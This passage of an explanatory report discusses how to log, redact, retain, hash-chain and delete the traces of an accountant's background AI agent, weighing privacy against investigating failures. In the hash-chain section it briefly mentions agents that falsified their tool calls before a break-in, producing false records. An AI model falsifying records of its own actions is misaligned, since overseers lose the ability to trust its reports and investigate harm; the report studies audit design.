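$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

To raise that chance to 90%, the filter would have to catch about 99.95% of mentions. One missed mention can identify him, because the archive uses the same code for him throughout. A reader who finds "Client 17" and "Keller" in the same sentence knows that every other remark about Client 17 is about Keller.

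It is safer to keep a detail away from the model in the first place. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the agent never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens. The user types a password into a form that encrypts it and sends it straight to the cloud browser. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026) describes paying for purchases through Link, a digital wallet that gives out a virtual card number in place of the real one. Neither the password nor the real card number should then appear in a trace unless the agent reads it elsewhere, such as in an old email.

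This approach works for secrets the agent can use without reading, but not for information it has to understand, such as a client's illness when it asks the tax office for more time.

#### Summaries and selective logging

A structured summary has a fixed set of fields, so a reviewer can search thousands of steps at once. AWS would include the time, several identifiers, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. The accountant's software company could count the letters from tax offices that were marked "routine" without opening any of them.

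Fixed fields can leave out the cause of a failure because someone chose them before it happened. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that usually looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order system rejects the lookup because it has received too many requests, and the agent falls back on generic advice. A summary with the fields "request: advice" and "outcome: advice given" would look normal. It would have no field for the order system's error message, which would explain the problem.

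Keeping full text only for risky actions matches how makers of consumer agents already think about approvals. Shi and DiFranzo cite SABER, a 2025 system by Cuadron and colleagues that separates actions that change something from less consequential steps. The company could keep the complete reasoning before every email, payment and deletion, and discard the rest. AWS lists recording only errors, a cruder form of selective logging, as a mistake because the remaining record is too incomplete to reconstruct what happened. Keeping only the reasoning before risky actions could cause the same problem, since the reasoning behind a payment may depend on something the agent read 15 steps earlier.

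A rule based on actions also misses failures to act, including the misfiled letter. The company could add a rule for these, such as keeping the full reasoning whenever the agent reads a letter from a tax office or a court and doesn't alert the accountant. Such letters are rare, so this would add few traces, but it covers only omissions that somebody thought of in advance.

The company can also keep less detail as traces age. It might keep the full text for 30 days, a redacted version for six months, and only times, tool names and approvals for a year. This goes against AWS's advice to redact before storage, but it gives the engineers a month to investigate using the full text.

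### Proving that a record is unaltered while still deleting from it

After the penalty notice arrives, the software company has a motive to change "routine" to "urgent, alert sent". A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text that has the same one. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint:

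$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar means "followed by". If someone edits Monday's entry, Monday's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

The company could still recompute the entire chain after the edit. To rule this out, it has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to somebody else. If the accountant's phone receives it every evening, the company can't rewrite Monday's records on Thursday without contradicting the fingerprint she already has.

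A chain also does not guarantee that an entry was true when the software recorded it. The agents that falsified tool calls before the Hugging Face break-in would have produced an intact chain of false entries.

A plain chain also conflicts with deletion, because nobody can check a fingerprint after the text it covers is deleted. Engineers have two main ways to avoid this conflict.

The first is to keep the text outside the chain. For each entry, the company generates a long random number $s_i$ and stores only a fingerprint of the number and the text:

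$$c_i = H(s_i \,\|\, x_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

The text and the random number are stored in an ordinary database. To erase the entry, the company deletes both, and the chain can still be verified because $c_i$ remains. The random number matters because private facts are often easy to guess. Without it, anyone who suspected that an entry was a diagnosis could quickly compute the fingerprint of every known diagnosis and see which one matched.

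The second way is to encrypt the text, put the encrypted version in the chain and store the key elsewhere. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies in backups that the company can't easily reach. This also works with storage that nobody can erase, such as storage with AWS's Object Lock setting, which AWS recommends for compliance logs. But destroying the key doesn't affect readable copies, such as a passage that an engineer pasted into a support ticket.

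The company also has to choose what each key covers. With one key per run, deleting the key to erase a remark about one client also erases the reasoning about every other client in that run. With one key per client, someone must decide which key protects a passage about two clients. If reading the passage requires both keys, either client can have it erased against the other's wishes, but if either key is enough, it can be erased only when both clients ask. Encryption can enforce either rule, but the company has to decide which client's wishes should prevail.

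Each deletion should add an entry to the chain that gives the date and the rule behind it. An auditor can then tell a trace that expired on schedule from one that somebody removed the day after a complaint.

#### CHAP as an example

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes an open format for recording work that people and agents share. A CHAP workspace records every message it accepts in a log that software can only add to. If the accountant changes the agent's draft from "Friday at ten" to "Friday at eleven", CHAP can store the exact change, her reason and a fingerprint of the content. It can also record her approval as a signed decision. The format distinguishes an agent that declines to decide from one that runs out of time or fails, which is useful because many logs show all three only as a lack of response.

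CHAP is better at recording who decided what than at recording why the agent made its proposal. As described, the log receives messages, so it would contain the agent's private reasoning only if the harness submitted it. Leaving that reasoning out makes a long retention period easier to defend, but the log can still hold sensitive facts; for example, the accountant's reason for moving an appointment might be "he has chemotherapy at ten".

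Version 0.2 of CHAP is a public draft that Shahid and colleagues consider stable enough for experiments and early pilots but not for formal claims of conformity. Two implementations, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests, but the tests of whether both reject the same invalid messages are incomplete. Signatures and outside audit are optional modules, so a company can run CHAP without either. The message format may also change before version 1.0, which could complicate replaying records years later.

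### Who may read a trace, and who checks the readers

A company can limit access by type of query as well as by role. An engineer investigating the tax letter needs the run in which the agent read it. She doesn't need to search for every passage about Keller since January, which would give her a profile of him. She can do her job if the software lets her open runs by number and requires separate approval for searches by name.

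An access log records who opened which trace, when, and for what stated reason. It can help others catch an employee who snoops, though it won't stop her from looking. To be useful for this, the log must be kept longer than the traces. Suppose an engineer reads about a neighbour's divorce in a trace on day 5, and the neighbour hears gossip about it in month four. If the log had been deleted with the trace on day 30, nobody could find out who had looked. Since the log can identify traces by run number and staff by name, keeping it for two years adds little private information about clients.

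In a company with eight employees, the engineer who reads traces may also administer the access log. The company could compensate by showing the log to an employee whose runs are recorded, such as the accountant. She could then ask why somebody opened 40 of her runs on a Sunday, and she would have more reason to ask than the engineer's other colleagues.

#### Aggregate analysis

Some questions can be answered without anyone reading a trace. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, analyses conversations in bulk. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, writes a description of each group and discards groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

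A company that applied this method to background agents could find that thousands of runs repeatedly postpone the same message. It would need to keep the traces only until the model had summarised them, so it could learn about common faults and still delete the traces within days.

Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides unusual failures. A method that does this would probably have dropped the six runs behind Anthropic's three security incidents. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, authorised staff can link results back to individual accounts, which makes it more useful for investigations but less private. A company that relied only on the more private version could fix its agent's recurring problems but would learn little about its rarest accidents.

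### What users can control

Users can see some of what an agent keeps. Duet inherits the memory of the user's Claude account, so the controls for that memory should also apply to what Duet has learned. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced a daily summary of what Claude remembered with separate entries, and in August it let users edit or delete them by topic. Separate entries help protect privacy because one fact can be removed without rewriting a summary.

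| What the accountant does | What happens | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects her mailbox | Duet and Claude get no new access | Whatever memory already holds from her mail |
| Pauses memory | Claude stops using memories and creating new ones | All existing memories |
| Deletes a topic | Claude's memory loses that topic | The conversation it came from, and related facts under other topics |
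| Resets memory | Claude permanently deletes all memories | Conversation history, unless she deletes that too |
| Deletes her account | Anthropic removes all stored information | Emails the agent has sent, and other companies' records |

The first row is the easiest to misunderstand. Help Net Security reports that disconnecting an app doesn't erase what Duet has already retained in memory. The accountant may well think that disconnecting her mailbox removes her clients' letters, but she also has to clear the memory.

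"Disconnect" has different effects in different Anthropic products. In the earlier Slack app, Anthropic deletes a user's past conversations within 30 days after she disconnects her account, but in Claude Tag, the transcripts of a member's direct messages remain after she selects Disconnect. A user who learned what the button does in one product would be wrong about the other. The makers could avoid this by asking users, when they disconnect, whether to delete what the agent has already learned.

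Pausing memory also gives users limited privacy, because paused memories stay in storage, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. Pausing is useful for keeping old information from influencing a task, but only deletion helps a user who is worried about theft.

#### Default settings and separate spaces

By default, Claude doesn't save memories about subjects such as health, religion or politics. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, it never saves some details, including government identification numbers. The article describes the default as covering the user's own health, religion or politics, so it is unclear whether a client's chemotherapy is also covered. Tax debt isn't among the listed subjects, so the most sensitive facts in an accountant's mailbox may be ones that Claude can save by default.

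Dividing work into separate spaces helps only if each space has its own memory. Each Claude project has its own memory. Duet's channels look similar, but they all share one memory, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). If the accountant opened one channel for her practice and another for her family, the agent could still bring up a client's debt in a conversation about her daughter's school.

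Incognito chats in Claude stay out of the saved history, memory and training. This works for a single question about a client's illness, but the accountant's agent needs notes from one run to the next. A workable version for background agents would keep memory for the length of one task, so the notes the agent made to arrange Keller's appointment would expire once the meeting was over.

#### Exports and local copies

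Claude users can export their data, delete conversations and change whether Anthropic may train on them, according to Anthropic's *Privacy Settings & Controls*. An export helps a user who wants evidence before she deletes her account, but it leaves a readable file on her laptop with no expiry date. An organisation's data export also leaves out Claude Tag's transcripts and memory.

Users can also expose records through their own choices. TechRepublic notes that chats which Claude users had shared appeared in Google Search in July.

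Businesses can go further and store everything themselves. The self-hosted Managed Agents mentioned earlier leave even the credentials with the customer, according to Anthropic's *Articles*. The customer then becomes responsible for deletion. This problem already arises when Claude Tag runs on a customer's own machines, because Anthropic's retention setting deletes Anthropic's copy but not the transcripts, uploaded files and program code on those machines. To have most of that data deleted at the end of each session, an administrator must switch on an option.

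#### The other consumer agents

Between them, Muse, Dots and Spark offer the read-only modes and approval requests described earlier. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, and disconnecting an account reduces how much more it can read. None of these controls affects what the agent has already read. A buyer comparing the four agents should therefore ask separately what each agent may do next and how to delete what it has stored.

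Third parties have very little control by comparison, unless they are large. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that a big online retailer blocked Muse from its shopping site soon after the launch, citing privacy and security risks. But Keller can't block an agent from reading a letter he has sent to his accountant. The accountant could give him a similar choice, for example by offering to exclude his messages from the agent's mailbox access, but then she would have to tell him about the agent.

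### When deletion should wait for an investigation

Suppose Keller complains on a Monday and the accountant deletes her agent's history that evening. As in the erasure request described earlier, only three runs concern the tax letter.

The company should delay deleting the traces of those three runs, because they bear on a specific event that somebody has identified, and destroying them would harm someone other than the user. It should delete the rest at once. If the agent had only embarrassed the accountant in front of a friend, the company should delete that trace when she asks, even if its engineers would have found it instructive. The engineers could ask her for a redacted copy, which she could refuse to give them.

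This rule protects only people who complain in time. If the accountant deleted the history on day 10 and Keller's penalty notice arrived on day 49, no hold would have prevented the deletion. A short delay before final erasure would help with complaints that arrive within days, but not with his. Refusing every deletion in case a dispute arises later would make the user's right to delete almost worthless. Losing some evidence is the better choice for a consumer agent whose typical mistakes cost money. It is harder to defend for an agent that can break into other people's computers, because the victims may not find out for months.

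The company should also tell the user what it has held back and until when. The notice would alert an attacker to an investigation, so the company needs to be able to delay it. The delay should have its own time limit, or delays will become routine.

### Three designs for the accountant's agent

Three complete designs illustrate the range of ways the software company could combine these choices. In all three, the company keeps times, tool names and approvals for a year, with clients identified by codes, and logs every access to a trace.

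- **Early deletion.** The company deletes all reasoning and message content after 7 days.
- **Long storage.** It keeps the full text for 180 days in a hash chain.
- **Short storage with holds.** It keeps the full text for 30 days, encrypted with one key per run. It keeps passages for 180 days if a monitor flags them, or if the agent has read a letter from a tax office or court without alerting the accountant.

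The table uses the earlier assumption of a 45-day mean delay. For the third design, it also assumes that the holds cover 40% of failures and 5% of the text.

| | Early deletion | Long storage | Short storage with holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in store | 0.8 million tokens | 21.6 million | 4.5 million |
| Failures with a surviving trace | 14% | 98% | 68% |
| Keller's letter, on day 49 | Gone | Available | Available |
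| Another client's chemotherapy | 7 days | 180 days | 30 days, longer if a hold applies |

Early deletion is best for the client with cancer, though he gains less than the table suggests. OpenAI's safety log may hold the same text for up to 30 days, so it could still exist after the software company deletes its own copy at 7 days. Keller loses the most from early deletion, because the log would show that the agent opened his letter and sent no alert, which might be enough to establish the mistake but not its cause. The accountant couldn't show whether the agent had misread the date or ignored it, and the company couldn't be sure of preventing a repeat.

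Long storage gives Keller and the engineers everything they need, but it also makes the same information available to anyone who breaks in during those six months or sues the accountant over something else. The junior bookkeeper's questions to the agent would also remain readable throughout that period, which could help or harm her depending on who may open them. The hash chain protects everyone against later tampering but doesn't protect their privacy.

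The third design preserves Keller's trace while keeping about a fifth of the text. The example makes the design look better than it is, because whoever wrote the rule already knew which mistake it had to cover. If the agent had instead misfiled a letter from Keller's landlord, the trace would have been gone by day 49. The holds can also keep private information when nothing has gone wrong. When the tax office replies about the extension for the client with cancer, its letter may mention his illness. If the agent sees no need for an alert, the company keeps that passage for 180 days.

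The third design is the best of the three for a company that can maintain the rules, manage the keys and review what the monitor flags. If nobody does that work, it has no advantage over early deletion. An eight-person company that never opened the held traces would be storing five times as much private text as under the 7-day rule, and Keller would still get no explanation.
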